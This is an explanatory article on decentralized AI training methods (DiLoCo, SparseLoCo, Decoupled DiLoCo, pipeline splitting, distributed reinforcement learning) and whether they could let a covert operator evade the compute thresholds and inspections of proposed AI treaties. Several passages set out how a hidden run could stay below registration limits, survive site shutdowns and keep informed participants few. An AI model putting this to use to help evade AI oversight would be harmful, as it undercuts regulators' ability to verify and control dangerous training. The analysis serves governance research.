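# Decentralized AI training across many compute owners and the evasion of AI treaties

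## What an AI treaty would limit and how it would be checked

Decentralized AI training means training one AI model on machines in many places, connected by ordinary internet links, instead of in a single large data center. It matters for arms control because many proposals to limit AI by law or treaty assume that serious training needs a very large building full of chips, which governments can find and monitor. A developer who doesn't need such a building might be able to train a forbidden model without being detected.

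Spreading a secret training run over many small sites may help hide it, but each site needs people to buy, house, connect and repair its machines, and any of them could go to the authorities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that if technicians were visiting tens of thousands of sites, no organizer could guarantee that all of them would stay silent. That argument might not apply to a run on a few dozen sites.

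### Measuring a training run

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. A training run is the computation that produces those weights. In the main phase of training a language model, computers give the model a piece of text, compare its prediction with the text that actually follows, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of words.

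The size of a run is the total number of operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The standard estimate is

$$C = 6ND$$

where $C$ is the total in FLOP, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the training of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights, at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which by this formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

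The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Since chips differ a lot in speed, policy proposals count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Slower chips count as a fraction of one, so fifty of Nvidia's older A100s come to a little under 16 H100-equivalents.

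Developers have good reasons to keep their chips together. The chips have to exchange results throughout the training run, and the links between servers in a modern data center carry 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) or more, thousands of times as much as a typical home connection. A single site also lets one team maintain everything, and lets chips share memory, so that a hardware failure does less damage. But keeping the chips together also makes them easier to detect. Rahman argues that nobody can hide a data center at the scale of the leading models, because power-grid monitoring and satellite images will reveal its large power consumption and physical footprint. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that infrared imaging can also detect the heat of an undeclared site.

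### A limit on runs and a limit on clusters

Lawmakers can set a threshold for training runs or for hardware. A training threshold is the amount of FLOP above which runs are banned, monitored or subject to reporting. A registration threshold is the size of chip cluster above which the owner must declare it to the authorities. The rules are meant to control large training runs, but outsiders can't measure a run's total FLOP, so lawmakers use the registration threshold to cover chips, which inspectors can find and count.

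*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that includes both limits. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, calls it the most restrictive proposal of its type in the literature. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to delay the creation of artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), potentially for decades.

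Each party would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP within its jurisdiction. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need a report in advance, with all the training code and data, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the facility had approved them in writing. (The commentary on this article mentions "reporting but not approval" for this band, which contradicts the article.) Runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP would be unrestricted. A separate ban would cover post-training, i.e. further training of an existing model, above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues added it because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and governments cannot recall the ones whose weights are public.

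These thresholds are low enough that the draft would forbid anyone to repeat training runs that several companies had already done. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$.

A treaty would limit FLOP because developers can estimate it before they start training, whereas they learn a model's capabilities only afterward, when it may be too late. FLOP also tracks capability roughly and cost rather well. Still, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a limit on capabilities would be better, since the worry is about what a model can do.

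Training FLOP is only a rough measure of a model's capability, because better algorithms and data give a stronger model for the same FLOP. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after the treaty took effect, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed $9 \times 10^{24}$ at the start. The cluster size that inspectors have to worry about would shrink just as fast, from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms. If some of that research continues anyway, small hidden sites become more dangerous every year.

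### The thresholds already in law

The European Union and California have training thresholds in force, but neither bans training above its threshold. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may contest the classification, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Ansari lists risk assessment, mitigation and the reporting of serious incidents among the resulting duties. Rahman also mentions safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

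California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. According to Rahman's summary, it requires transparency and incident reports, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the models, and sets penalties of up to $1 million.

A registration threshold has a precedent too. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and his successor revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded $10^{20}$ operations per second and had networking above 100 Gbit/s. That speed is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, over 6,000 times the size at which the MIRI draft would start requiring registration.

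Ansari compared the EU rules, the executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme and found that all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check whether a company had reported every run. A developer who wants to evade the European threshold therefore faces no inspectors searching for its chips. Dispersing the chips would help hide a training run only if someone were looking for it, as inspectors would be under a treaty. No treaty limiting AI training was in force in April 2026, when Ansari placed international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage", and Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their own proposal did not exist.

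### How inspectors would check

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. Some methods are unilateral, such as studying satellite images or using spies, and the rest need cooperation from the state under scrutiny. Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods are of limited use for rules about computation, since a photograph of a data center does not reveal what its chips are calculating. Ansari points out that power readings alone do not show whether a data center is training an AI or running, say, a climate simulation. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

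The MIRI draft relies heavily on cooperation. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each party would locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Each party would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The coalition could monitor the declared facilities with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements, and could rerun a declared computation to check the declaration.

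All this applies to chips that the authorities know about. To find the others, the draft relies on sales records, intelligence work, challenge inspections (visits to a suspected site at another party's demand) and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect the search to get harder as clusters shrink. They say data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They still set the threshold at 16 chips, though MIRI admits that a cluster of this size "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable".

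The choice of 16 makes more sense next to the training threshold. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, and reach half of their theoretical maximum, which halves it again. Sixteen of them then perform about $1.58 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per second, so the time to reach the ban is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.58 \times 10^{16}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 730 \text{ days}.$$

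An undeclared cluster could pass the lower threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP and break the reporting rule in 7.3 days, but it would need two years to produce a banned model and 20 years to reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. The 16-H100 limit also affects very few individuals, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and few people own that many.

This calculation is weak because it assumes a single cluster working alone. A hundred clusters of 16, if they could work together with no loss of efficiency, would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in the same 7.3 days that one cluster needs for $10^{22}$. Real networks lose some efficiency, and the less they lose, the less the registration threshold protects the ban.

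### What counts as one cluster

Scher and colleagues saw this coming and tried to deal with it in the definition of a "covered chip cluster", the unit that owners must register. In the original text of November 2025 it means any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to one networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They stand in the same place. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, make a covered cluster.
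- The bandwidth between the separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The 25 Gbit/s threshold is slower than the links that AI hardware normally uses but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, so a hobbyist will not cross it by accident. It was also meant to keep unmonitored clusters from joining up to train a dangerous model, because developers considered consumer connections too slow to be practical for training.

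The bandwidth test alone would miss a small dispersed run. Ten sites with links of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) each have a combined bandwidth of only 1 Gbit/s. Read literally, the test adds up all the links, so it would catch a network with more than 250 of them. But under the last condition, any chips that work together on one job over a network form one cluster, however slow the connection, and the owner has to register them if they exceed 16 H100-equivalents in total. Another article forbids parties to split up clusters to escape registration. So the original draft already prohibited dispersed training above its limits, as MIRI stresses.

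Enforcement is much harder. Under the original definition, a set of 16 H100s in a rented office is legal unless it is connected to other sets elsewhere. An inspector can count the chips, but the owner can deny any connection, and Rahman doubts that the authorities could always prove that one site belongs to a larger run. (MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition, which forces an evader to use smaller sites.) Enforcement is harder still if the government itself is behind the run. Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects inside the coalition among the main threats to their treaty, and acknowledge that a country could sabotage the search for chips on its own soil.

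The slowness of ordinary internet connections was supposed to make up for this. If sites below the registration threshold could not train a large model together in a reasonable time, it would matter less that inspectors cannot find them all. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, that training across scattered data centers will work with minimal losses, and conclude that verification must reach small data centers as well as large ones. Rahman gives a concrete reason for this pessimism. Low-communication training, in which sites work separately for many steps between exchanges of compressed updates, can in theory run on less than 100 Mbit/s, 1/250 of the bandwidth in the draft's test.

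## How a model can be trained over slow connections

Conventional training relies on chips exchanging results almost instantly, but much of that exchange is unnecessary. Machines can exchange results less often than they do in a data center, send only a small part of them, and keep computing while the data travels. These techniques usually make the model slightly worse for the same amount of computation, so a developer who disperses a run needs more FLOP to train an equally good model.

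### Why ordinary training fails over the internet

A node is a self-contained set of chips at one place. In data-parallel training, the usual way to divide a run, each node holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and all the replicas start out identical. At every step, the nodes split a batch of text among themselves. Each node uses its share to compute a gradient, a list with one number per weight that indicates how that weight should change to reduce the prediction error. The nodes then average their gradients and all make the same change to their weights, which keeps the replicas identical.

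The trouble is that this average has to travel at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, on connections that upload 60 Mbit/s, a typical speed for consumers. A node has to send 671 billion numbers and receive as many, at 32 bits each:

$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds} \approx 8 \text{ days}.$$

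DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. At eight days per step, the run would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange between nodes can take at most ten minutes, the same connection can only handle a model of about 600 million weights, less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek's.

### DiLoCo

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in which each copy of the model trains alone for many steps before the machines share results. It builds on local SGD, which Sebastian Stich analyzed in a 2018 paper. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains a model by repeatedly moving its weights a small step against the gradient. In local SGD each machine does this on its own data, and the machines occasionally average their weights. Charles, Teston and colleagues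 (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trace the idea back to 1993 and note that researchers have reinvented it several times under different names.

A round of DiLoCo with $M$ replicas goes as follows:

1. All nodes start from the same global weights, $\theta^{(t-H)}$.
2. Each node trains its replica for $H$ steps on its own part of the data, without any contact with the others. These are the inner steps. The nodes use AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, which sets the size of each change from running averages of past gradients. Node $m$ ends up with the weights $\theta_m^{(t)}$.
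3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is the pseudo-gradient:

$$\Delta_m^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-H)} - \theta_m^{(t)}$$

4. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Delta_m^{(t)}$$

5. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the old global weights, and every node takes the result as its new starting point:

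$$\theta^{(t)} = \text{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-H)}, \Delta^{(t)}\right)$$

If the outer optimizer only subtracted the average from the old weights, the old weights would cancel out and leave $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \theta_m^{(t)}$, the plain average of the replicas, as in local SGD. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also has momentum, which means it keeps a running total of earlier averages and moves further in directions that stay consistent from round to round. Douillard and colleagues found that this gives much better models than plain averaging.

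Nobody has a complete theory of why DiLoCo works, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Charles and colleagues point out that the outer optimizer treats the averaged pseudo-gradient as a gradient, although it is generally not the gradient of any function.

Since the nodes exchange data once every $H$ steps, the total amount of data falls by a factor of $H$. According to Epoch AI, the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 inner steps with only a small drop in performance. For a large model, this greatly reduces the bandwidth needed, but not enough for an ordinary connection. Charles and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth a run would need for its chips to spend half their time computing and half waiting for data. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, data-parallel training needs 127 Gbit/s, while DiLoCo needs 2 Gbit/s with 100 inner steps and 0.7 Gbit/s with 300. Even 0.7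 Gbit/s is seven times the 100 Mbit/s that Rahman considers sufficient in theory, and the chips would still be idle half the time.

Raising $H$ further can also make the model worse. Charles and colleagues tried values from 1 to 300 and found that exchanging after every step ($H = 1$) gave the worst models. For values above 1, the models got worse as $H$ rose, although the effect was smaller for larger models.

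### Compressing what the nodes send

The remaining savings come from sending less in each exchange. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both lose information, so developers often add error feedback, in which each node saves what it didn't send and adds it to the next round's update. Small changes that keep recurring in the same direction then add up until they are large enough to be sent.

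SparseLoCo combines all of these with DiLoCo's separate training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. In round $t$, node $r$ computes its pseudo-gradient $\Delta_r^{(t)}$ as before and then sends

$$\hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)} = Q\left(\text{Top-}k\left(\beta e_r^{(t)} + \Delta_r^{(t)}\right)\right),$$

where $e_r^{(t)}$ is the record of unsent changes, Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries, and $Q$ quantizes them. The factor $\beta$, here 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly. Whatever the node did not send goes into the record for the next round:

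$$e_r^{(t+1)} = \beta e_r^{(t)} + \Delta_r^{(t)} - \hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}.$$

Lidin and colleagues divided the weights into chunks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest entries from each chunk. Two bits per entry encode its value, which means that a node can only tell the others which of four levels the entry is closest to. Another 12 bits give its position in the chunk, since $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. Sending every value at 32 bits would take 146 times as much data:

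$$\frac{4096 \times 32}{64 \times (2 + 12)} = \frac{131{,}072}{896} \approx 146.$$

For a model with 72 billion weights, compression shrinks each node's upload per round from 288 gigabytes (GB) to about 2 GB. Most of that 2 GB encodes positions. In theory, each position needs only about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that an encoding this compact took too much extra work.

The 2 GB covers only the upload. Each node also downloads every other node's update, about 37 GB per round with 20 nodes, and averages them itself. Lidin and colleagues report that each node was limited to 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down, and that the exchange took 70 seconds on average after every 20 minutes of computing, which kept the chips busy about 94.5% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at those speeds the upload alone would take 143 seconds and the download about ten minutes,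 leaving the chips busy only about two thirds of the time. Either the links were faster than the stated limits or the nodes moved less data than the settings would require.

Each node's upload stays the same size however many nodes take part, but its download grows with every node that joins, so the number of nodes affects estimates of the bandwidth a hidden run would need. A hub that added up the updates and sent back one compressed result could avoid most of this growth, but it would have to compress the data a second time and lose a little more information.

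How coarsely developers can quantize pseudo-gradients seems to depend on the rest of the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) reports that cutting them from 16 bits per value to 4 raised the model's prediction error on unseen text by only 0.09%. At 2 bits the error rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%. SparseLoCo works with 2 bits, probably because its error feedback recovers much of the information lost in rounding. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) tested SparseLoCo on small models, with 178 million to 2 billion weights, and mostly on eight nodes. Covenant-72B shows that the method also works for a much larger model, although nobody trained the same model in a data center for comparison.

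### Exchanging data while computing

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but not the peak load on the connection. The nodes compute for a long time without sending anything, then all send a whole model's worth of numbers at once while their chips sit idle. In the 2024 INTELLECT-1 run, nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then took seven or eight minutes to exchange results.

Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, divides the weights into fragments that the nodes exchange at different times. With 24 fragments and 24 inner steps, for example, the nodes exchange one fragment after every step, which keeps traffic steady. After sending a fragment, they continue training while they wait for the averaged version, then merge it when it arrives a few steps later. By then it is slightly out of date, but a short delay does little harm. According to Epoch AI, Streaming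 DiLoCo with 4-bit quantization needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data-parallel training.

Spreading the Covenant-72B exchange over its 20 minutes of computing would lower each node's average upload rate to 13 Mbit/s, which many home connections can handle. With 20 nodes, each would still download at an average of about 250 Mbit/s.

Epoch AI estimates how much larger a model INTELLECT-1's operators could have trained by hiding the exchange behind the computation. A model $n$ times as large takes $n$ times as long to exchange. Its developers would also want more computing power to train it, and this shortens the computing part of each round by a factor of about $n^{0.7}$. The exchange just fits when

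$$\frac{38}{n^{0.7}} = 7n, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \left(\frac{38}{7}\right)^{1/1.7} \approx 2.7.$$

This is less than the factor of five one might expect from the ratio of 38 minutes to seven, because a faster run leaves less time to hide the exchange.

### Carrying on when a node drops out

In Streaming DiLoCo, the nodes still have to synchronize together, so if one is slow or crashes, the others have to wait. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, uses a central program, the syncer, to let each node train at its own speed without waiting for the others. The syncer collects a fragment from whichever nodes are ready, averages their versions of it, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result back to all the nodes.

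The syncer waits for a minimum number of nodes before it updates the weights. The team set this minimum at one and added a short grace period, no longer than the nodes' spare time, in which other nodes could still send their updates. The team tested this on eight nodes with two generations of Google's chips and deliberately uneven speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. With a minimum of one and no grace period, the chips were never idle, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer often updated the weights using only one node's update. Adding the grace period kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back up to 37.0. The syncer also gives a node's update more weight if the node has processed more text since its last exchange.

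A node that joins mid-run or returns after a long absence copies the current weights and optimizer settings from a healthy node. It stores the updates that arrive during the copying, applies them once the copy is complete, and starts training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) tested the method with simulated chip failures. It assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Ordinary training spent 27% of the cluster's time on useful work, or 58% with software that removes broken chips from the run. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight nodes spent 88%. A hidden run would use far fewer chips, so these failures would matter less. But if inspectors shut down one site, the effect on training would be the same as if it had crashed, and the other sites could continue without it. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, so a rule that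 counts AI chips would not cover it.

The bandwidth needed depends on how fast the nodes compute. In the team's simulation of a model with 5 billion weights on eight sites, data-parallel training with one-second steps needs 198 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit values needs 0.84 Gbit/s, or 0.17 Gbit/s if each step takes five seconds, because the nodes have longer to send the same data. A site with a few slow chips can therefore use a slower connection than a site with many fast ones, which suits a developer who has to keep every site small.

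The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight nodes in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The run was about as fast as one in a single data center, while data-parallel training over the same links took more than ten to twenty times as long. The team concedes that this comparison is "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large data-parallel run between regions would arrange for more bandwidth. The links also connected Google's own data centers and were 20 to 50 times as fast as a 100 Mbit/s connection.

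Another way to avoid waiting is to stop requiring the nodes' replicas to match exactly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (June 2026) describes a method that only keeps them close to one another. In its experiments, the chips spent much more of their time computing and the run coped better with failed connections, while the models learned about as well as under DiLoCo or nearly so.

### Splitting a model that does not fit on one node

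All the methods so far require every node to hold a complete replica of the model, which takes more memory than the weights alone because the AdamW optimizer stores two more numbers for each weight. A model with 72 billion weights therefore requires 216 billion numbers, or 432 GB at 16 bits each, plus memory for the gradients and intermediate results. Lidin and colleagues expected every node in their run to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A limit on the memory of unregistered sites, such as the one MIRI has added to its draft, would therefore restrict the size of the models that could be trained this way.

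Developers can get around the limit by dividing the model across nodes. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and in pipeline parallelism each node holds only some of them. The first node runs the text through its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next node. After the last node makes its predictions, the nodes pass corrections back along the chain. Each replica is then spread across a group of nodes, and several such groups could still use DiLoCo among themselves.

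The nodes in a chain have to exchange data at every step, and the amounts are large. The width of Covenant-72B, i.e. the number of values that pass between its layers for each token, is 8,192. Each node processed 192 texts of 2,048 tokens per step. If Lidin and colleagues had cut the model in two, the activations crossing the cut at 16 bits per value would have come to

$$192 \times 2048 \times 8192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 6.4 \text{ GB}$$

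per step, with as much again coming back. Over a round of 30 steps this makes almost 390 GB, compared with the 2 GB that a node actually uploaded.

This is less of a problem for larger models. In their 2023 work on a method called SWARM, Ryabinin and colleagues observed that doubling a model's width doubles the activations but quadruples the computation, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting. The activations can also be compressed. The company Pluralis Research confines each layer's activations to a small set of directions, which Epoch AI says can shrink them by up to 100 times. In the example above, a 100-fold reduction would leave about 4 GB per round, close to the size of a SparseLoCo update.

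Pluralis has used layer splitting to train models of about 8 billion weights, one of them on volunteers' machines. These models are about a ninth the size of Covenant-72B, so the evidence for layer splitting over the internet is weaker than for dispersed replicas. A chain of nodes is also more fragile, because one missing node holds up all the others unless the software routes work around it, as SWARM does.

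### What dispersal costs

Each exchange achieves less as the number of replicas grows. Decoupled DiLoCo found that the pseudo-gradients of different nodes point in almost unrelated directions. Averaging $M$ pseudo-gradients of equal length therefore gives a result shorter than each of them by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$, because much of what one node learned cancels against the others. Larger outer steps partly compensate for this.

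Charles and colleagues measured the loss in quality most carefully. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with ordinary data-parallel training and with DiLoCo on 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas. Every model was trained on 20 tokens per weight, and the DiLoCo nodes exchanged results every 30 steps. The team searched for the best learning rate (which sets the size of each change to the weights) and batch size for each combination, so that poor settings would not distort the comparison. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion weights, which they trained with up to four replicas.

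The table gives the loss under ordinary training and the percentage by which DiLoCo's loss differed from it. Loss is the model's average error in predicting unseen text, so lower is better.

| Weights | Ordinary training | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
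| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained |

DiLoCo with a single replica does slightly better than ordinary training, even though there are no other replicas to exchange results with, so the outer optimizer must be useful in itself. Each further doubling of the number of replicas makes the 2.4-billion-weight model worse. Charles and colleagues stress that this penalty shrinks as models grow. With four replicas, however, it was about 0.3% at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion weights, so it may have stopped shrinking. Alternatively, the settings for the two largest models may have been slightly off, since the team predicted them instead of tuning them.

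A difference of 1% sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly with additional computation that making up 1% is expensive. In these experiments the loss was proportional to about $N^{-0.096}$, where $N$ is the number of weights. Since the number of tokens grew in proportion to $N$, the FLOP grew with $N^2$. The factor by which a run with eight replicas needs more FLOP than a run with one, to reach the same loss, is therefore roughly

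$$\left(\frac{2.351}{2.317}\right)^{2/0.096} \approx 1.35,$$

where 2.351 and 2.317 are the losses of the 2.4-billion model with eight replicas and with one. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their model sizes together gives about 1.6, and comparing eight replicas with ordinary training gives about 1.25. Epoch AI's own reading of these experiments is 1.5, which means that a third of the computation is wasted.

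The FLOP that remain after this deduction are the run's local-equivalent compute. By Epoch AI's figure, a dispersed run that performs $10^{24}$ FLOP on eight replicas produces a model about as good as a single-site run of $6.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. A treaty that counts the FLOP performed is therefore a little stricter on dispersed runs than on single-site ones. The difference is a factor of 1.5, which is small compared with the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Scher and colleagues assume.

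The Decoupled DiLoCo results suggest that the waste may be even lower for larger models. A model with 9 billion weights trained on eight nodes averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 with ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. With ordinary training, the text score rose by about five points between the 5-billion and the 9-billion model, and the larger model took 3.5 times as much computation. At that rate, wasting a third of the computation should have lowered the score by one to two points, but the text scores showed no such drop. However, test scores are noisier than loss, and the team had also improved the method by averaging the lengths and directions of the pseudo-gradients separately, so that the combined change does not shrink as nodes join.

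With sixteen nodes, even the improved method did a little worse. A model with 2 billion weights scored 33.6 on the image tests, down from 37.6 with eight nodes, while its text score hardly changed. The team expects larger models and longer runs to reduce the difference. Training on more text did help with eight nodes, where the 2-billion-weight model was slightly behind ordinary training after 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion.

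Other researchers still consider the problem unsolved. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (July 2026) reports that DiLoCo produces worse models for the same FLOP as the number of nodes or inner steps rises, which makes it hard to scale up without losing efficiency. The paper explores model merging as a remedy, using techniques that combine separately trained models without their changes interfering with one another.

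Controlled comparisons have covered at most 16 replicas and about 10 billion weights. Covenant-72B, a larger model trained on up to 20 nodes in each round, scored about as well as some data-center models of similar size. But those models used different training data and methods, so the comparison can't measure how much computation was wasted by spreading the training across distant nodes.

### Why reinforcement learning disperses more easily

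Everything above concerns pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the model, particularly its reasoning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

Writing the attempts takes more chip-hours than working out the corrections, according to Epoch AI, even though the corrections take more operations. This is because a model writes one token at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each token, so they spend much of their time waiting for memory.

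Generating attempts is easy to spread across many machines because the machines don't need to exchange gradients. They download the current weights and send back text. At four bytes per token, an attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which even a slow connection can upload in a fraction of a second. These machines also need less memory than training nodes because they don't store optimizer data.

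The large transfer is the download of new weights. For a model with 32 billion weights at 16 bits each, the download is 64 GB and takes about 17 minutes at 500 Mbit/s. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines keep generating attempts during the download with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind. The training software then has to run these attempts through the latest version before it can compute the corrections, which takes some extra computation.

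The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an existing model with 32 billion weights and collecting attempts at problems from more than 800 nodes. A model learns nothing from a group of attempts at the same problem if they all score the same, so the company discarded these groups and the nodes had to generate more. Generating attempts ultimately took four times as much computation as updating the weights. An operator who copied this arrangement would still need some well-connected chips for the updates, but could spread the other four fifths of the computation over machines that have no contact with each other.

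Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that is easiest to spread across small sites. It starts from an existing model, such as one whose weights are public, so it falls under the MIRI draft's separate, stricter limit for post-training.

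## Who owns the machines and who knows what they are for

The operator of a training run is the party that organizes it and wants the model. An operator can use many sites that belong to only a few owners, and can use machines from many owners without telling them the purpose. The numbers of sites, owners and informed participants can therefore differ. An informed participant is a person or firm that takes part and knows, or could work out, that somebody is training a prohibited model.

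People debating decentralized training often conflate the number of sites, the number of owners, and the number of people who know what the machines are for. Suppose a company installs its own chips at 100 sites and tells the technicians that the machines render films. The project has 100 sites, one owner, and perhaps a dozen people who know its real purpose. If 100 universities instead agree to lend one cluster each, the project still has 100 sites, but it now has 100 owners and at least 100 people who know.

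Using more sites lets each one be smaller and draw less power, but it also makes it more likely that inspectors will find one by accident. More owners leave more records of contracts and payments, and with more informed participants, more people could go to the authorities. An operator would therefore want many small sites and very few informed participants. Whether it can get both depends largely on whose machines it uses.

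### Distributed and decentralized training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which policy debates often conflate. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates one run across several distant pools of chips. In decentralized training, a community provides the chips and nobody coordinates the run centrally.

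They also sort models by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had one party and one location. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one party and several locations, and INTELLECT-1 had many of both. They give no example of many parties in one location, only a question mark, but a commercial building where several firms keep their own servers would fit.

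Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training as having many contributors and no coordinator, but the runs so far meet only the first condition. Their conference slides list the absence of a coordinator as still "to be achieved". Even INTELLECT-1, their main example, had a coordinator, Prime Intellect. Every node sent a signal every two seconds to a master record, which dropped any node that sent nothing for six seconds, so whoever held the record had a live list of the machines in the run.

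The two terms also don't specify what the owners of the machines know. A developer who rents servers from ten cloud companies under false pretenses is doing distributed training by this definition, and so is a developer who owns every chip, but only the first has to worry that one of the cloud companies will become suspicious.

### Four arrangements

A compute owner is a party that owns chips used in the run, whether or not it is the operator. Dispersed runs fall into four types, depending on who the compute owners are and what they know.

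| Arrangement | Compute owners | What the owners know | How machines join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-owner run | The operator alone | Everything | The operator installs them |
| Hired-capacity run | Many outside firms or people | That they are renting out machines, but not why | By rental contract |
| Partner run | A closed group | The purpose of the run | By invitation |
| Open run | Anyone who meets the technical conditions | Whatever the operator has announced | By running the operator's software |

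Some participants are hard to classify. A landlord who rents a basement to the operator owns none of the chips, so he is not a compute owner and the run is still a single-owner run. Whether he is an informed participant depends on what he can find out. To him, a legal rack looks the same as one that secretly works with chips elsewhere. If he learned that his tenant had identical racks in 40 other basements, he could work out what they were for. A single-owner run might therefore involve dozens of landlords and electricians but few informed participants.

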